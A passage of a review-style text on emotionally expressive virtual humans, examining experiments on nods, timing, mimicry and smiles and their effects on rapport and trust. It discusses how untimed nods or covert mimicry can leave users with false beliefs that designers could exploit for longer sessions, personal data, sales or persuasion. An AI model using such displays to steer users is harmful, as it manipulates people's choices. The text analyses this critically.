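# Emotionally Expressive Virtual Humans: Rapport, Trust and Manipulation

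## Virtual humans and the meaning of rapport, trust and engagement

A virtual human is a software-driven character with a visible face or body that converses with a person. Researchers also call it an embodied conversational agent. It speaks aloud and, while talking or listening, looks at the user, nods, smiles and shifts its posture. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) traces this research to the early 1990s. Software could not yet converse naturally, so developers worked mostly on faces, gestures and tone of voice. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have since made natural conversation possible, and companies are bringing virtual humans that use them to market. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (Hamada and Gu, 2026) mentions the animated 3D companions that xAI added to its Grok app in July 2025 and a 5.5-inch desktop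 hologram that Razer announced in January 2026.

Gedeus, Good and colleagues (2026), in *TANDE*, asked 36 people aged 18 to 25 to talk with an animated woman about stressful events in their own lives. One participant wrote afterwards that the character "nodded during key emotional moments as I spoke". The nods came from a timer that ran only while the software detected speech and fired at random intervals averaging seven seconds, regardless of what the participant was saying.

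The nods may well have helped this person, since it is easier to tell painful things to a listener who seems to follow. But the participant also came away with a false belief about why the character nodded, and a company could exploit such a belief to get longer sessions, more personal information or a sale. Does the display then help the user or manipulate them? As a working definition, manipulation is influence that is wrongful because of how it affects a person's choice.

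It matters whether a character's effect comes from its face, its expressive movement, its well-timed responses to the user or its warm words. A finished product usually combines all four. Every version of the character that participants met in TANDE had a face and used sympathetic words. The character nodded in two of the three versions, but the nods did not depend on what the person said.

### Agents and avatars

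Researchers call a virtual human an avatar if a person controls it and an agent if software alone does. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* (Gratch, Wang and colleagues, 2007) tested both in one experiment. Some participants retold a video to a character that copied the head movements and posture of a human listener sitting out of sight. Others retold it to a character controlled by a program, which analyzed the speaker's voice and head movements to generate nods and posture shifts. The experimenters told both groups that the character represented the human listener.

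Commercial usage often ignores the distinction between avatars and agents, as does much engineering work. Hamada and Gu, for example, call their figure an avatar although its mouth follows an AI's voice. The distinction matters to users because only an avatar's nod is evidence that somebody is listening. *Real-time Generation of Listener Nodding via Prediction of Kinematic Parameters* (2026), which presents a method for producing nods from conversational speech, warns that an interface must not suggest that a live human controls nods generated by a model.

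### From the user's voice to a moving face

Lim and Yalçin describe the classic design as a loop in which sensors pick up the user's voice, face or movements, a controller selects a response, and the character expresses it. Current systems keep this loop but use neural networks within it.

*EmbodiedHead* (Zhang, Shen and Li, 2026) gives a language model a head that listens and speaks in real time. The system takes in sound from the user's microphone and the synthetic speech of the language model's reply. A scheduler merges them into a single stream, cut into windows of 100 video frames. It adds unused reply audio first, then fills any remaining room with the latest microphone sound. Each frame is labelled +1 for speaking if its sound came from the language model, or −1 for listening if it came from the microphone. When Zhang and colleagues removed the label, the network had to infer its role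 from the sound alone, and in doubtful cases the mouth opened while the character was supposed to be listening.

The next step turns sound into movement. A hundred numbers per frame describe the facial expression, and a few more describe the pose. The network starts from random noise, x₀, and has to arrive at a plausible stretch of motion, x₁. During training it sees points on the straight line between the two,

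xₜ = x₀ + t(x₁ − x₀), with t running from 0 to 1,

and learns to predict the direction of travel, x₁ − x₀, given the sound, the labels and the preceding motion. Because the path is straight, four steps along it are enough to produce usable motion, where older methods of this family need many. A renderer draws the result as a photographic-looking head, at 59 frames a second on one graphics card.

Zhang and colleagues trained EmbodiedHead on about 27 hours of video of real people, including 3.9 hours chosen for listening behavior. When the head nods at a user, it reproduces how filmed people moved while similar sound was playing. The system has no camera and does not estimate what the user feels. Whoever runs it partly decides how animated the character appears, because a setting controls the size of head movements. With the same audio, the head is restrained at 0.1 and far more expressive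 at 0.9. Twenty-two volunteers compared clips from EmbodiedHead with clips from three earlier systems and preferred it, counting ties, in at least 68.6 percent of comparisons on each criterion. They judged realism, lip movement, listening and turn-taking, but were not asked whether they trusted the head or felt any connection to it.

Other systems also use a camera. TANDE takes about five webcam images a second and assigns each one of eight labels, such as happiness, sadness or contempt. A language model receives the current label and the conversation so far, then writes a reply and specifies the facial expression to go with it. The system then synthesizes the speech, synchronizes the lips and animates the body. *A Platform for Interactive AI Character Experiences* (Wampfler, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes Digital Einstein, an installation built around an armchair and a large screen.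 Its software uses a camera to detect whether somebody is sitting down, estimate the visitor's age and gender, and recognize returning faces. It classes visitors as inattentive if they turn their heads more than 20 degrees away.

Digital Einstein also shows how long such a loop takes. The software waits one second to be sure the visitor has finished speaking. It then takes an average of 1.16 seconds to write the reply, 1.03 to rewrite it to fit the character's personality, 0.61 to choose an emotion and 0.4 to synthesize the voice. The face needs half a second of audio before it can start to move. The total is 4.7 seconds, which is long for a conversation, so the character plays a thinking animation to cover the delay.

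It is easy to misread where a virtual human's facial emotion comes from. In Digital Einstein, a second language model assigns the character's finished reply one of seven emotion labels and an intensity. The therapy agent in *Mind Companion* (2026) gets its facial emotion from the pitch, energy and rhythm of its own synthetic voice. A sad face on either character therefore reflects the software's own output, and the user's feelings affect it only to the extent that they have already shaped the character's words.

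### Rapport and social presence

Rapport is the sense of connection in a conversation. The standard analysis, *The Nature of Rapport and Its Nonverbal Correlates* (Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal, 1990), divides it into three components. Mutual attentiveness is an intense shared interest in what the other is saying or doing. Positivity is friendliness and care. Coordination is the feeling of being in sync, with smooth turn-taking and few misunderstandings. The three usually occur together, but not always. Teenage boys about to fight are attentive without being friendly, and people on a busy crosswalk coordinate their steps without interest in one another. Old friends in a heated argument may show little warmth but still be well coordinated.

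People judge rapport differently as they get to know each other. At a first meeting, they expect some awkwardness and judge rapport mainly by warmth and attention. Later, they give less weight to politeness and more to coordination. Tickle-Degnen and Rosenthal add that a person who feels neither interest nor warmth can create a feeling of rapport in someone else by displaying both. They argue that coordination is harder to fake because it requires taking the other person's perspective.

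That argument was about people, but it applies rather directly to virtual humans. Nods and smiles are easy to animate, and they are among the components of rapport that matter most at a first meeting. A single laboratory session reproduces a first meeting, so a good result after ten minutes is weak evidence about the tenth conversation. Rapport between people is also mutual, but a questionnaire for users measures only one side of it. Gratch and colleagues had speakers rate ten statements from 0 to 8, including "I think the listener and I established a rapport". They also counted hesitations in the speakers' talk, because behavior can change without people noticing or reporting it.

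Social presence, the feeling of being with another social being, is a more basic reaction. People can feel it even with someone they find boring or hostile. Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues (2026), in *Automated social presence in artificial agents*, pooled 165 studies with 54,917 participants on agents that evoke this feeling, and describe earlier findings about its effects as mixed and fragmented. An experiment by Huo, Li and Lin (2026), in *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust*, illustrates why presence should be measured separately from trust. They showed 536 people in China a video in which an openly artificial presenter gave health advice about sleep. A more human-like presenter, with more realistic looks and different gestures and phrasing, raised social presence but had no significant direct effect on trust in the information. Huo and colleagues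 did find a statistical path from presence through the presenter's credibility to trust, but they measured all three at the same time, so the causal order remains an assumption.

### Trust, engagement and benefit

Rated trust is how trustworthy people say an agent is, while behavioral trust is shown by what they do, such as risking money on the agent's word in a game or taking its advice. Rapport does not guarantee either kind of trust. In the 2007 experiment, speakers gave the software-driven listener rapport scores that were not significantly lower than those for a face-to-face human listener, but rated it less trustworthy, at 3.65 against 4.89 on a scale from 0 to 7.

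The usual behavioral measure of trust is the trust game, which *The Influence of Facial Features on the Perceived Trustworthiness* (2025), a study of social robots, explains as a gauge of the financial risk a participant will accept. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) combines a version of the game with survey questions. Participants receive 100 points, worth real money, and send any number x of them to the AI, where x is the measure of trust. The researchers triple that amount, the AI returns some number y, and the participant ends up with (100 − x) + y. Someone who sends 40 points and gets 60 back finishes with 120; if nothing comes back, 60 remain. Participants know that the AI aims to maximize its own points, so sending a lot risks real money, while giving a high rating on the survey question "How much do you trust the AI system?" does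 not.

Most of the evidence is self-reported. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a systematic review of research on trust and the unease that near-human figures can cause, counts 46 studies that used only self-report and seven that also observed behavior. In five of those seven, participants made decisions about hypothetical scenarios or static images. The review found no study that measured behavioral trust in a live interaction with an agent. Reported intentions do not establish behavior either. Huo and colleagues asked viewers whether they would use the sleep advice, and caution that they did not observe whether anyone used it.

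Engagement can mean how much and how long a person interacts, though some researchers, such as Gedeus and colleagues, use the word for a questionnaire score. Wampfler and colleagues counted conversational turns at two public events and report higher engagement at a scientific conference (5.67 turns per session) than at a technology fair (4.84). These counts don't measure whether visitors learned anything about relativity, and those at the conference may have been more curious to begin with. By either definition, engagement is a poor measure of benefit, because a user may stay longer with a tutor that teaches well or with one that explains things too slowly. To establish benefit, researchers have to measure something the user has reason to want, such as learning, better health or a sounder decision.

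### Social responses to computers, and how to read the experiments

The most influential explanation for why people feel rapport with software is that computers are social actors, an idea Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass developed in the 1990s. They argued that people apply social rules to machines automatically, even while denying that machines deserve social treatment. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) describes their experiments, in which people returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favored a computer on their own team. The experiments used simple machines, and each usually involved one short interaction.

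Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated one of the theory's founding experiments. A computer tutored each participant, gave them a test and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. In the 1994 original, people gave higher ratings on the same machine (5.6 against 4.5), apparently out of politeness. In the repetition, both groups averaged 5.7. Heyselaar suggests that people treat technology socially only while it is new. That may be right, but participants who assumed that the two machines shared data could have been polite on both. The experiment also deliberately used only plain text, so it doesn't show how people respond to a character with a face and a voice.

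The experiment has a between-subjects design, meaning that each person took part in only one condition and the researcher compared the groups. In a within-subjects design, each person goes through every condition, as in TANDE, where all 36 participants met all three versions of the character in varying order. Differences between individuals matter less in this design, but people can notice what changes between versions and adjust their answers.

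A control condition leaves out the feature under study and keeps the rest. TANDE's control character spoke and looked at the participant but never nodded. It also made no gestures while talking, so comparing it with the nodding version tests nodding and gestures together. Hamada and Gu built Deskmate to allow a cleaner comparison, in which the same commercial voice AI has a moving face, a still face or no face. Even then, a face may change what people say and therefore what the AI answers, and the measured effect would include those changes. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested the effect of the face.

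Cohen's d, the common measure of effect size, divides the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The original politeness effect was about 1.6, which is very large, and came from a study with ten people per condition. Heyselaar's study, with 132 participants, found an effect of −0.03. The margin of error around that figure runs from roughly −0.4 to 0.3, which rules out an effect close to the original size but not a small one.

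By the usual rule, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large in fewer than 5 percent of such experiments. Failing that test does not show that two things are equal. Gratch and colleagues concluded that their software-driven listener was "as good as human listeners" at creating rapport because the averages, 5.04 and 5.53, did not differ significantly. But with groups of 24 and 20 speakers, a simple comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if the true gap is at least about 0.9 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a gap half that size. To show equality, researchers have to specify in advance how small a difference would be unimportant, then collect enough data to rule out anything larger.

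The same caution applies to the timed nods. Gedeus and colleagues found no significant difference in rapport between the three versions of their character (p = .559, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large in more than half of such experiments). They based their estimate that 22 participants would suffice on a pilot with ten people, and they acknowledge that a larger sample might have shown an effect. Of the 36 participants, 14 preferred the version that only nodded, 12 the still one, and eight the one that nodded and said "mhm"; two had noticed no difference.

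## How nods, timing and mimicry make people feel heard

People telling a story usually check as they go whether the listener is following. The listener nods or murmurs "mhm" without taking over the turn, signals that linguists call backchannels. Human listeners tend to give them at particular moments, such as when the speaker's pitch drops, so a nod conveys goodwill and also suggests that the listener has followed so far. A timer like TANDE's can imitate the goodwill, but to imitate following, software has to tie each nod to what the speaker is doing at that moment, which researchers call contingent feedback. This requires sensors and fast analysis, so it matters whether speakers respond to the timing or just to the nods.

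### How the Rapport Agent listens

*Virtual Rapport* (Gratch, Okhmatovskaia and colleagues, 2006) describes a virtual listener called the Rapport Agent, a life-sized head on a monitor to which a person tells a story. A stereo camera tracks the speaker's head. The software detects nods and shakes from the head's movement and works out where the speaker is looking from the head's angle. Because the speaker sits in a fixed chair, the head's position also shows how the upper body is leaning.

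A second program measures the pitch of the voice every 20 milliseconds, classifies the sound as silent, normal or loud, and records whether the pitch varies widely or narrowly over a stretch of speech. It also marks moments when a listener would be likely to respond, using a method that Nigel Ward and Wataru Tsukahara based on the melody and rhythm of English and Japanese speech.

A set of rules turns these features into behavior. In an earlier version, each feature had one fixed response. The character nodded when the speaker's voice dropped in pitch or grew louder, and it shifted its gaze or posture when the speaker stumbled over a word. If the speaker changed posture, looked away, nodded or shook their head, the character did the same. This was so repetitive that it felt like talking to a robot.

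The Rapport Agent therefore adds chance and context. When the software detects a suitable moment for a backchannel and the character is looking straight ahead, one example rule gives

P(nod) = 0.6 and P(look up) = 0.2,

which presumably leaves a one-in-five chance of no response. Other rules can keep the character in a given state for a set time, so that it does not react to everything at once.

These responses don't depend on the meaning of what the speaker says. The software does not convert speech to text, and it would nod at the same fall in pitch whether the speaker was reading out a recipe or confessing something. The character also has no facial expressions, and many people who tried it missed them.

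### Nods in the 2006 experiment

For the first experiment, Gratch and colleagues recruited 30 employees of their institute. Each watched a Sylvester and Tweety cartoon and then described it to another participant behind a screen. The experimenters said that the figure on the monitor reproduced this listener's movements. In fact, the Rapport Agent controlled the figure for 16 of the 28 speakers in the analysis. For the other 12, the figure followed a random script with the same animations except nods and head shakes.

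Speakers who saw the responsive figure talked for a median of 189 seconds, compared with 99 for the others, and used 432 words instead of 300. They also had fewer disfluencies (stutters and pause fillers such as "um") per second, 0.13 compared with 0.21. Both groups produced about the same number in total, so the rate was lower because the longer stories contained more fluent speech.

The questionnaires gave weaker evidence of an effect. Only about 30 percent of speakers with the responsive figure said they felt a connection with their listener, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. With so few people and only "yes", "no" and "not sure" as answers, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. The groups did differ in their opinions of the figure, as three quarters of the speakers with the scripted figure were indifferent to it, while those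 with the responsive figure found it either helpful or disturbing. Some tried not to look at it so they could concentrate, and several complained of badly timed nods.

During the sessions, some people answered a nod with "yes" or a nod of their own. Others asked the figure whether it had got the story so far and went on only after it nodded. These people were treating the nod as an answer to a question that the software could not have understood. Whether a designer who allows this deceives them belongs in the discussion of manipulation. Two people with the scripted figure said they had kept their stories short because the listener seemed uninterested. The script contained no signs of boredom, so they must have read boredom into the missing nods.

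The experiment cannot show that timing matters, because the scripted figure not only moved at random moments but also never nodded. A figure that nodded at random might have done just as well as the Rapport Agent.

### Timing in the 2007 experiment

Gratch and colleagues addressed this in a 2007 experiment in which speakers retold two video scenes about sexual harassment at work. Twenty speakers had a face-to-face listener, 20 had a figure that relayed a human listener's movements, and 24 had the Rapport Agent. To test timing, the researchers showed a fourth group of 24 a replay of the movements the agent had made for an earlier speaker. This group got roughly as many nods, in the same style, but at moments unrelated to their own speech. If they talked for longer than the earlier speaker, the replay started again.

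The speakers believed every figure represented a human listener, so the results show how people respond to nods they attribute to a person. That belief can itself change how people respond to a nod.

| Average for speakers | Replayed nods | Rapport Agent | Relayed human listener | Face to face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapport (0–8) | 4.79 | 5.04 | 4.46 | 5.53 |
| Listener trustworthy (0–7) | 4.56 | 3.65 | 4.40 | 4.89 |
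| Feedback helpful (0–8) | 5.44 | 5.73 | 4.43 | 5.85 |
| Feedback distracting (0–8) | 3.64 | 2.62 | 4.15 | 2.45 |
| Speaking time (seconds) | 144 | 131 | 139 | 115 |
| Words | 403 | 345 | 353 | 319 |
| Pause fillers | 14.00 | 13.08 | 15.40 | 6.75 |
| All disfluencies | 19.56 | 17.00 | 19.10 | 11.30 |

When all four groups were compared, the Rapport Agent and its replay did not differ significantly on any measure. The evidence for timing comes from a second analysis, in which Gratch and colleagues paired 12 speakers who had seen a replay with the 12 speakers the agent had originally responded to. Speakers who saw a replay, in which the nods were not timed to their speech, produced more pause fillers (15.75 against 8.00), more fillers per minute (6.11 against 3.80) and more disfluencies overall (22.17 against 11.75). They also used more words (459 against 299), though this result was borderline.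 Rated rapport did not differ significantly. *Creating Rapport with Virtual Agents* presents these results as the first experimental evidence that the timing of a virtual listener's feedback matters.

That evidence is weaker than it looks. Longer stories contain more stumbles, and dividing average disfluencies by average story length gives about 4.8 per 100 words with untimed nods and 3.9 with timed ones, a much smaller gap than the raw counts suggest. The 12 speakers analysed from the timed-nod group were also unusually fluent for that group. They averaged 8 pause fillers, while all 24 averaged 13.08, so the 12 left out must have averaged about 18, more than the speakers who saw the replay. The researchers also examined about 20 measures of rapport and mention no correction for testing so many. Well-timed nods may help people speak smoothly, but the experiment gives no good reason to think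 they raise the rapport people report.

The effect could be larger for shyer people. In *Does the Contingency of Agents' Nonverbal Feedback Affect Users' Social Anxiety?*, Kang, Gratch and colleagues (2008) looked at shyness in the same four conditions. Among speakers who saw replayed nods, the shyer ones felt less rapport and more embarrassment, and thought they had told the story less well. Shyness was strongly associated with embarrassment (a standardized coefficient of 0.69) and less strongly with rapport (−0.44). They found no significant associations of this kind with the Rapport Agent or with human listeners.

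This fits the idea that shy people are quicker to take an ill-timed nod as inattention. But the association being significant in one group of about two dozen people and not in the other does not show that the groups differ, and the analysis did not test that difference directly. Shy people also did not measurably benefit from good timing, though they fared no worse than others when they had it.

### Trust and talking time

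In a 2007 experiment, speakers trusted the Rapport Agent less than a face-to-face listener, although they rated its feedback about as helpful. The agent's lack of facial expressions cannot fully explain this, because the relayed human listener had none either and scored 4.40 for trustworthiness, against the agent's 3.65. The agent may have seemed insincere because it responded so readily to every cue, but the experiment did not test this. The trust rating also came from a single question about a "listener" whom the speakers had also met in person, and who worked for the experimenters in the Rapport Agent and replay conditions.

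The relayed listener had a real person behind it who was hearing the story, but speakers still found its feedback less helpful and more distracting than the Rapport Agent's. Gratch and colleagues suggest that human listeners often responded with facial expressions, which the equipment did not transmit, while the program always produced a visible nod or shift of posture. Feeling heard depended on the signals that reached the speaker, and having a real person listen was neither necessary nor enough.

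Talking time is a poor guide to rapport. In 2006, people talked almost twice as long to the responsive figure, which the researchers took as a sign of engagement. In the paired analysis of 2007, people said less to the responsive figure than to its replay, which the researchers took as evidence that timing matters. In the full table, speakers reported the most rapport face to face, where they talked for the shortest time.

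Both patterns make sense because feedback can encourage a storyteller to add detail but can also save a speaker from repeating what the listener has already understood, as Gratch and colleagues noted in 2006. The topics also differed. People may enjoy embellishing a cartoon, but they are likely to choose their words more carefully when describing sexual harassment to a stranger.

### Copying the user's movements

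The Rapport Agent nodded at cues in the speaker's voice and also copied some of the speaker's movements. Psychologists have long reported that people think better of someone who subtly mimics them, which they call the chameleon effect. *Digital Chameleons* (Bailenson and Yee, 2005) tested whether a program could produce this effect.

*Mimicry the best form of flattery for computers too* (Jarrett, 2005) describes the procedure, in which sixty-nine students put on virtual reality helmets and saw the head and shoulders of a digital speaker. The speaker gave a 195-second argument about a proposed campus security policy. For half the students, it copied their own head movements after a four-second delay, and for the other half, it repeated the previous participant's movements. This control is the model for the 2007 replay condition, since both groups saw natural human movement but only the first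 group saw their own.

Participants rated the mimicking speaker as more persuasive and more likable. Unlike the people who talked to the Rapport Agent, they knew they were facing a program. *When computers mimic us, we love what we hear* (2005), a news report on the experiment, adds that participants who were mimicked generally kept the speaker in view, while some of the others turned away. The extra attention may partly explain why the mimicking speaker was more persuasive.

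Eight participants noticed the mimicry, and Bailenson and Yee left them out of the analysis, so the finding applies only to people who did not notice it. The program mimicked about half of the 69 participants, so those eight were nearly a quarter of the people it mimicked. Jarrett reports the researchers' warning that designers could use such mimicry to manipulate people, since a program can copy every user as often and as subtly as its designers want.

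Whether people notice that an agent is mimicking them depends on how it copies their movements. In *Detecting digital chameleons*, Bailenson, Yee and colleagues (2008) had pairs of people try to distinguish each other from a computer agent using only movement in a single dimension. When the agent mimicked them, they identified the other human less often than chance, apparently because they took the copied movement as a sign of a person. In a second experiment with full head movements, people noticed mimicry more often when the agent moved like a mirror image than when it turned the other way or copied the movement on a different axis.

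### Later tests of mimicry

*Testing the relationship between mimicry, trust and rapport in virtual reality conversations* (Hale and Hamilton, 2016) is the most careful later test. Participants took turns describing photographs with life-sized female characters on a projector screen. One character copied the participant's head and upper-body movements after a delay of one or three seconds, while the other replayed movements recorded from someone else.

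The 50 participants in the first study reported slightly more rapport with the mimic (0.69 against 0.63 on the rating scale, p = .02), but not significantly more trust, similarity, closeness or smoothness. Hale and Hamilton also calculated a Bayes factor of about three, meaning the data were about three times as likely if mimicry affected rapport as if it did not. This counts as weak support for an effect.

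They then ran a second study with 40 new participants and published their hypotheses and method of analysis beforehand, so they could not choose the most flattering analysis afterwards. Each participant met four characters, two of European and two of East Asian appearance, and one of each pair mimicked the participant with a three-second delay. Mimicry had no significant effect on liking, rapport or trust. In a virtual maze, participants followed a character's advice in 61 to 64 percent of trials whether or not it had mimicked them. This time the data were 3.7 times as likely if mimicry had no effect on rapport as if it had one.

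Hale and Hamilton calculated that the second study had a 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the first one's. That figure somewhat overstates the second study's power, because a small first study that finds a significant effect tends to exaggerate the effect's size. Trust ratings leaned in the expected direction (p = .06), so a small effect remains possible. Hale and Hamilton consider the first result a probable false positive and conclude that copying head and torso movements alone doesn't substantially increase rapport or trust.

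Other attempts to reproduce the 2005 finding have had similarly mixed results. Hale and Hamilton describe a study by Verberne and colleagues that used the same mimicry program with two characters. Mimicry increased liking and trust for only one of them. Gratch and colleagues mention an experiment by Winslow Burleson in which a similar intervention made no significant difference on several measures.

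*Using mimicry of body movements by a virtual agent to increase synchronization* (2018) tested people with schizophrenia and a comparison group. When the agent mimicked them, both groups moved their arms more and reported more comfort on one of three questions, but they were not significantly more willing to meet the agent again.

None of these experiments repeats the original exactly. Bailenson and Yee's participants listened to a speech with little to do but look at the speaker, whereas Hale and Hamilton's were busy with a task and heard the character talk about photographs. Mimicry may matter more when listeners have no other basis for judging the speaker. The original effect may also have been smaller than it appeared.

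The direction of the copying may also affect how people respond. If a person tilts their head to the left, a character facing them can tilt towards the same side of the room, like a mirror, or towards its own left. *The Reverse Chameleon Effect* (Casasanto, Casasanto and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in conversations with a virtual agent. People whose movements the agent mirrored tended to rate it more favorably than people it did not copy, but those it copied towards its own left or right rated it less favorably. Direction cannot explain Hale and Hamilton's null result, because their characters also mirrored people, but the finding does show that copying someone's movements is not enough to make them like a character.

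The effect of mimicry also depends on what the character copies. In *Achieving affective human–virtual agent communication* (Numata, Sato and colleagues, 2020), people's mood improved when an animated chick returned their smiles, whether they believed a person or a computer controlled it. But a smile also has effects of its own, whether or not it copies someone else's.

### Mimicry and synchrony

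Mimicry experiments usually mix form with timing, because a character that repeats a user's movement both copies its form and responds at a certain time. In *Unpacking the Distinct Roles of Mimicry and Synchrony in Emotion Regulation*, Pruss, Alimardani and colleagues use "mimicry" only for matching form, usually after a delay of three to five seconds, and "synchrony" for matching timing, whatever the movement. Two people moving to the same beat are in synchrony even if one moves her shoulders and the other his foot.

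By this distinction, Hale and Hamilton's comparison of one-second and three-second delays does not isolate synchrony, because the character copied the movement at both delays. The Rapport Agent also combined synchrony and mimicry. It nodded when the speaker's pitch dropped, which was a timed response but not a copy, and it copied the speaker's shifts of posture.

Few studies have examined synchrony with virtual humans. Pruss and colleagues describe one in which people represented by virtual bodies felt closer to others who moved in time with them. In another, people played a mirror game with a character whose movements the software loosely linked to their own. They found the interaction more fluid with this link than without it, and could not tell the character from a human partner.

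Pruss and colleagues have planned an experiment to separate form from timing. Eighty students are each to hold four five-minute conversations about subjects such as loneliness or academic stress with a virtual coach. While the student talks, the coach will do one of four things:

- repeat the student's movement within two seconds, matching both form and timing;
- repeat it after three to five seconds, matching only its form;
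- respond within two seconds with a different movement from another part of the body, matching only the timing;
- move at random.

If an untimed copy works as well as a timed one, the effect comes from the form of the movement. Designers can focus on timing instead of imitation if a different but prompt movement works as well as a copy. The published plan contains no results yet.

The distinction may not matter much even among people. *Are You on My Wavelength?*, a study of ordinary conversations, identified mimicry and fast nodding by listeners as social signals. It did not test whether either predicts how much the partners like each other afterwards, because a reliable test would have needed a much larger sample.

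### Untimed nods in TANDE

Most of these experiments used characters that could not hold a conversation. The Rapport Agent only listened, and Bailenson and Yee's speaker recited a prepared message. A virtual human with a language model can answer, and people may be better able to judge whether it has followed them from its answers than from any nod. In TANDE, Gedeus and colleagues tested what nods add when a virtual human can also answer.

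Gedeus and colleagues based the frequency of the nods on human conversation. From a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations, they selected those between a young adult and somebody of another age, and counted the young adult's backchannels. The average was 8.2 per minute of the partner's speech, or one about every 7.3 seconds. The software varies this gap by up to 35 percent, so it ranges from about 4.8 to 9.9 seconds. The gaps don't depend on what the user is saying, so the researchers could compare kinds of backchannel without also changing the timing.

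As with rapport, neither nods alone nor nods with "mhm" made a significant difference to perceived empathy (p = .489) or questionnaire scores for engagement (p = .264). The character that gave no backchannels scored slightly higher on average for rapport and engagement. Women rated all three versions higher than men did for rapport and empathy, so this difference is not evidence that women respond more to nods.

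The written comments were more favorable to nodding than the scores were. Twenty-five of the 36 participants described the nods positively. Thirteen appreciated "mhm" as a sign of attention, while 15 had mixed feelings about it or disliked it. One said it felt like being cut off all the time, and another found it too loud, since people say "mhm" more quietly than they talk.

Speakers probably forgive random timing more easily in a nod, because it is silent and they miss it when they are looking elsewhere. If the character nods about every seven seconds, some nods will also fall on important moments by chance, which is enough to explain why one participant thought the character had nodded at emotional moments.

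TANDE does not contradict the 2007 result. It compared untimed nods with no nods, so it could not show what well-timed nods would do. To protect participants' privacy, the researchers made no audio recordings, so they also could not count pause fillers and disfluencies, the only kind of measure on which timing seemed to help in 2007.

### Feedback that fits the emotion

*Empathic Grounding* (Arjmand, Nouraei and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with a talking robot. It builds on grounding, a concept the psychologist Herbert Clark developed to describe how people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. A listener's continued attention is weak evidence of understanding, a nod or "uh huh" is somewhat stronger, and a reply that shows what the listener has taken the speaker to mean is stronger still. Arjmand and colleagues argue that when someone talks about an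 emotional experience, the evidence has to cover the emotion as well as the facts.

In one study, a Furhat robot, a physical head with an animated face projected onto it, interviewed people about a recent episode of pain. A hidden operator chose when the robot asked each question, but its reactions to the answers were automatic. In the empathic version, software classified the person's facial expressions while they spoke, and a language model received the two most frequent labels along with the question and the answer. The model then wrote a short sympathetic reply, chose one of five emotional states for the robot to display, such as concerned or happy, and chose whether the robot should nod. In the neutral version, the robot kept a neutral face, said something like "Noted." or "OK." and nodded at random.

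The nine people who met the empathic robot rated it significantly higher for empathic listening, emotional intelligence and working alliance than the eight who met the neutral one. Working alliance here means the bond between a client and a helper, which Arjmand and colleagues use as their measure of trust. Liking averaged 5.78 out of 7 for the empathic robot and 3.63 for the neutral one, and the sense of mutual understanding averaged 4.78 and 3.13. The paper's text also lists satisfaction as a significant difference, but its table gives p = .074.

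In interviews, all nine people who talked to the empathic robot said it had listened to them. Three of the eight who talked to the neutral robot said the same, and one person in that group said, "I didn't really get the feeling it was listening as much as recording." Both versions often interrupted people because they treated long pauses as the end of an answer. Six of the eight people with the neutral robot mentioned the interruptions, compared with four of the nine with the empathic one. Sympathetic replies may make people more tolerant of bad timing, though with groups this small the difference could easily be due to chance.

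This result and TANDE's can both be true because the two experiments varied different things. All three versions of TANDE's character replied with sympathy, so even the one that never nodded resembled Arjmand's empathic robot in what it said. TANDE therefore tested what untimed nods add to a sympathetic conversation, and found that they add little or nothing. Arjmand and colleagues tested the effect of replacing "Noted" with sympathy. Their neutral robot also nodded, but it still seemed like a recorder.

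Clark's ranking may explain this, because it places a sentence that reflects what somebody has just said above a nod as evidence of understanding. Once people get such sentences, nods may add little. The Rapport Agent could not speak, and in 2006 its nods were the only sign that anybody was following. Gratch and colleagues had already warned in 2007 that such general signals may not be enough for emotional stories. They cited research by Janet Bavelas and colleagues, who found that people telling emotional stories expected a response to the key events and struggled to tell the story well without it. Gedeus and colleagues likewise suspect that their character's words mattered more than its movements.

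The explanation is plausible, but Arjmand's experiment cannot confirm it. The empathic robot also had a more expressive face, used kinder words and chose its nods to suit the answer, so any of these could have produced the higher ratings. With groups of eight and nine, a difference in averages must exceed about one standard deviation to be statistically significant, and significant effects in such small studies tend to be overestimates. An experiment could test whether nods matter only when the words are poor by combining both neutral and sympathetic words with timed nods, untimed nods and no nods.

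Feedback about emotion is also riskier than a simple nod because it can be wrong about something specific. One participant smiled while confirming that they had recently been in pain. The software labelled the smile as happiness, the language model inferred resilience, and the robot said, "I appreciate your honesty and strength." Without the facial label, the robot would have looked concerned and said that it understood the person's pain. Arjmand and colleagues present this as an example of face reading improving the response. It may have done, but people also smile out of politeness or embarrassment, particularly when talking to a robot in a laboratory.

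The interviews were meant to find out how much pain people had been in, and the people who felt better heard did not clearly give a more accurate account of it. Arjmand and colleagues compared what participants told the robot with their answers to standard pain questionnaires. Reports of how far pain interfered with daily life matched the questionnaire more closely in the empathic group than in the neutral group (correlations of 0.81 and 0.51). For pain intensity, one standard scale gave nearly equal correlations for the two groups, and the other gave a higher correlation for the neutral group (0.83 against 0.64).

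## What smiles and other facial expressions do to trust

A nod mainly indicates that a listener is following. A smile can also suggest that the listener is friendly or willing to cooperate, so it could affect trust more directly. *Trust in AI Agent*, a systematic review for designers of social robots, reports that people consider happy faces more trustworthy and trustworthy faces happier. But a developer or a program chooses the numbers that define a virtual human's smile. In experiments, changing those numbers has sometimes increased trust a great deal, sometimes made no difference and once made people less willing to take advice.

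### What can vary in a synthetic expression

Researchers often describe facial expressions with the Facial Action Coding System, which numbers each visible movement and grades its strength from A (a trace) to E (the maximum). Action unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips, unit 25 parts the lips, and unit 6 raises the cheeks and wrinkles the skin beside the eyes. Psychologists call a smile that includes unit 6 a Duchenne smile and have long associated it with real enjoyment. In *Establishing Rapport with Conversational Agents*, Wong (2012) gave a listening character a faint resting smile by combining units 6 and 12 at strength B, and a full smile by raising unit 6 to E.

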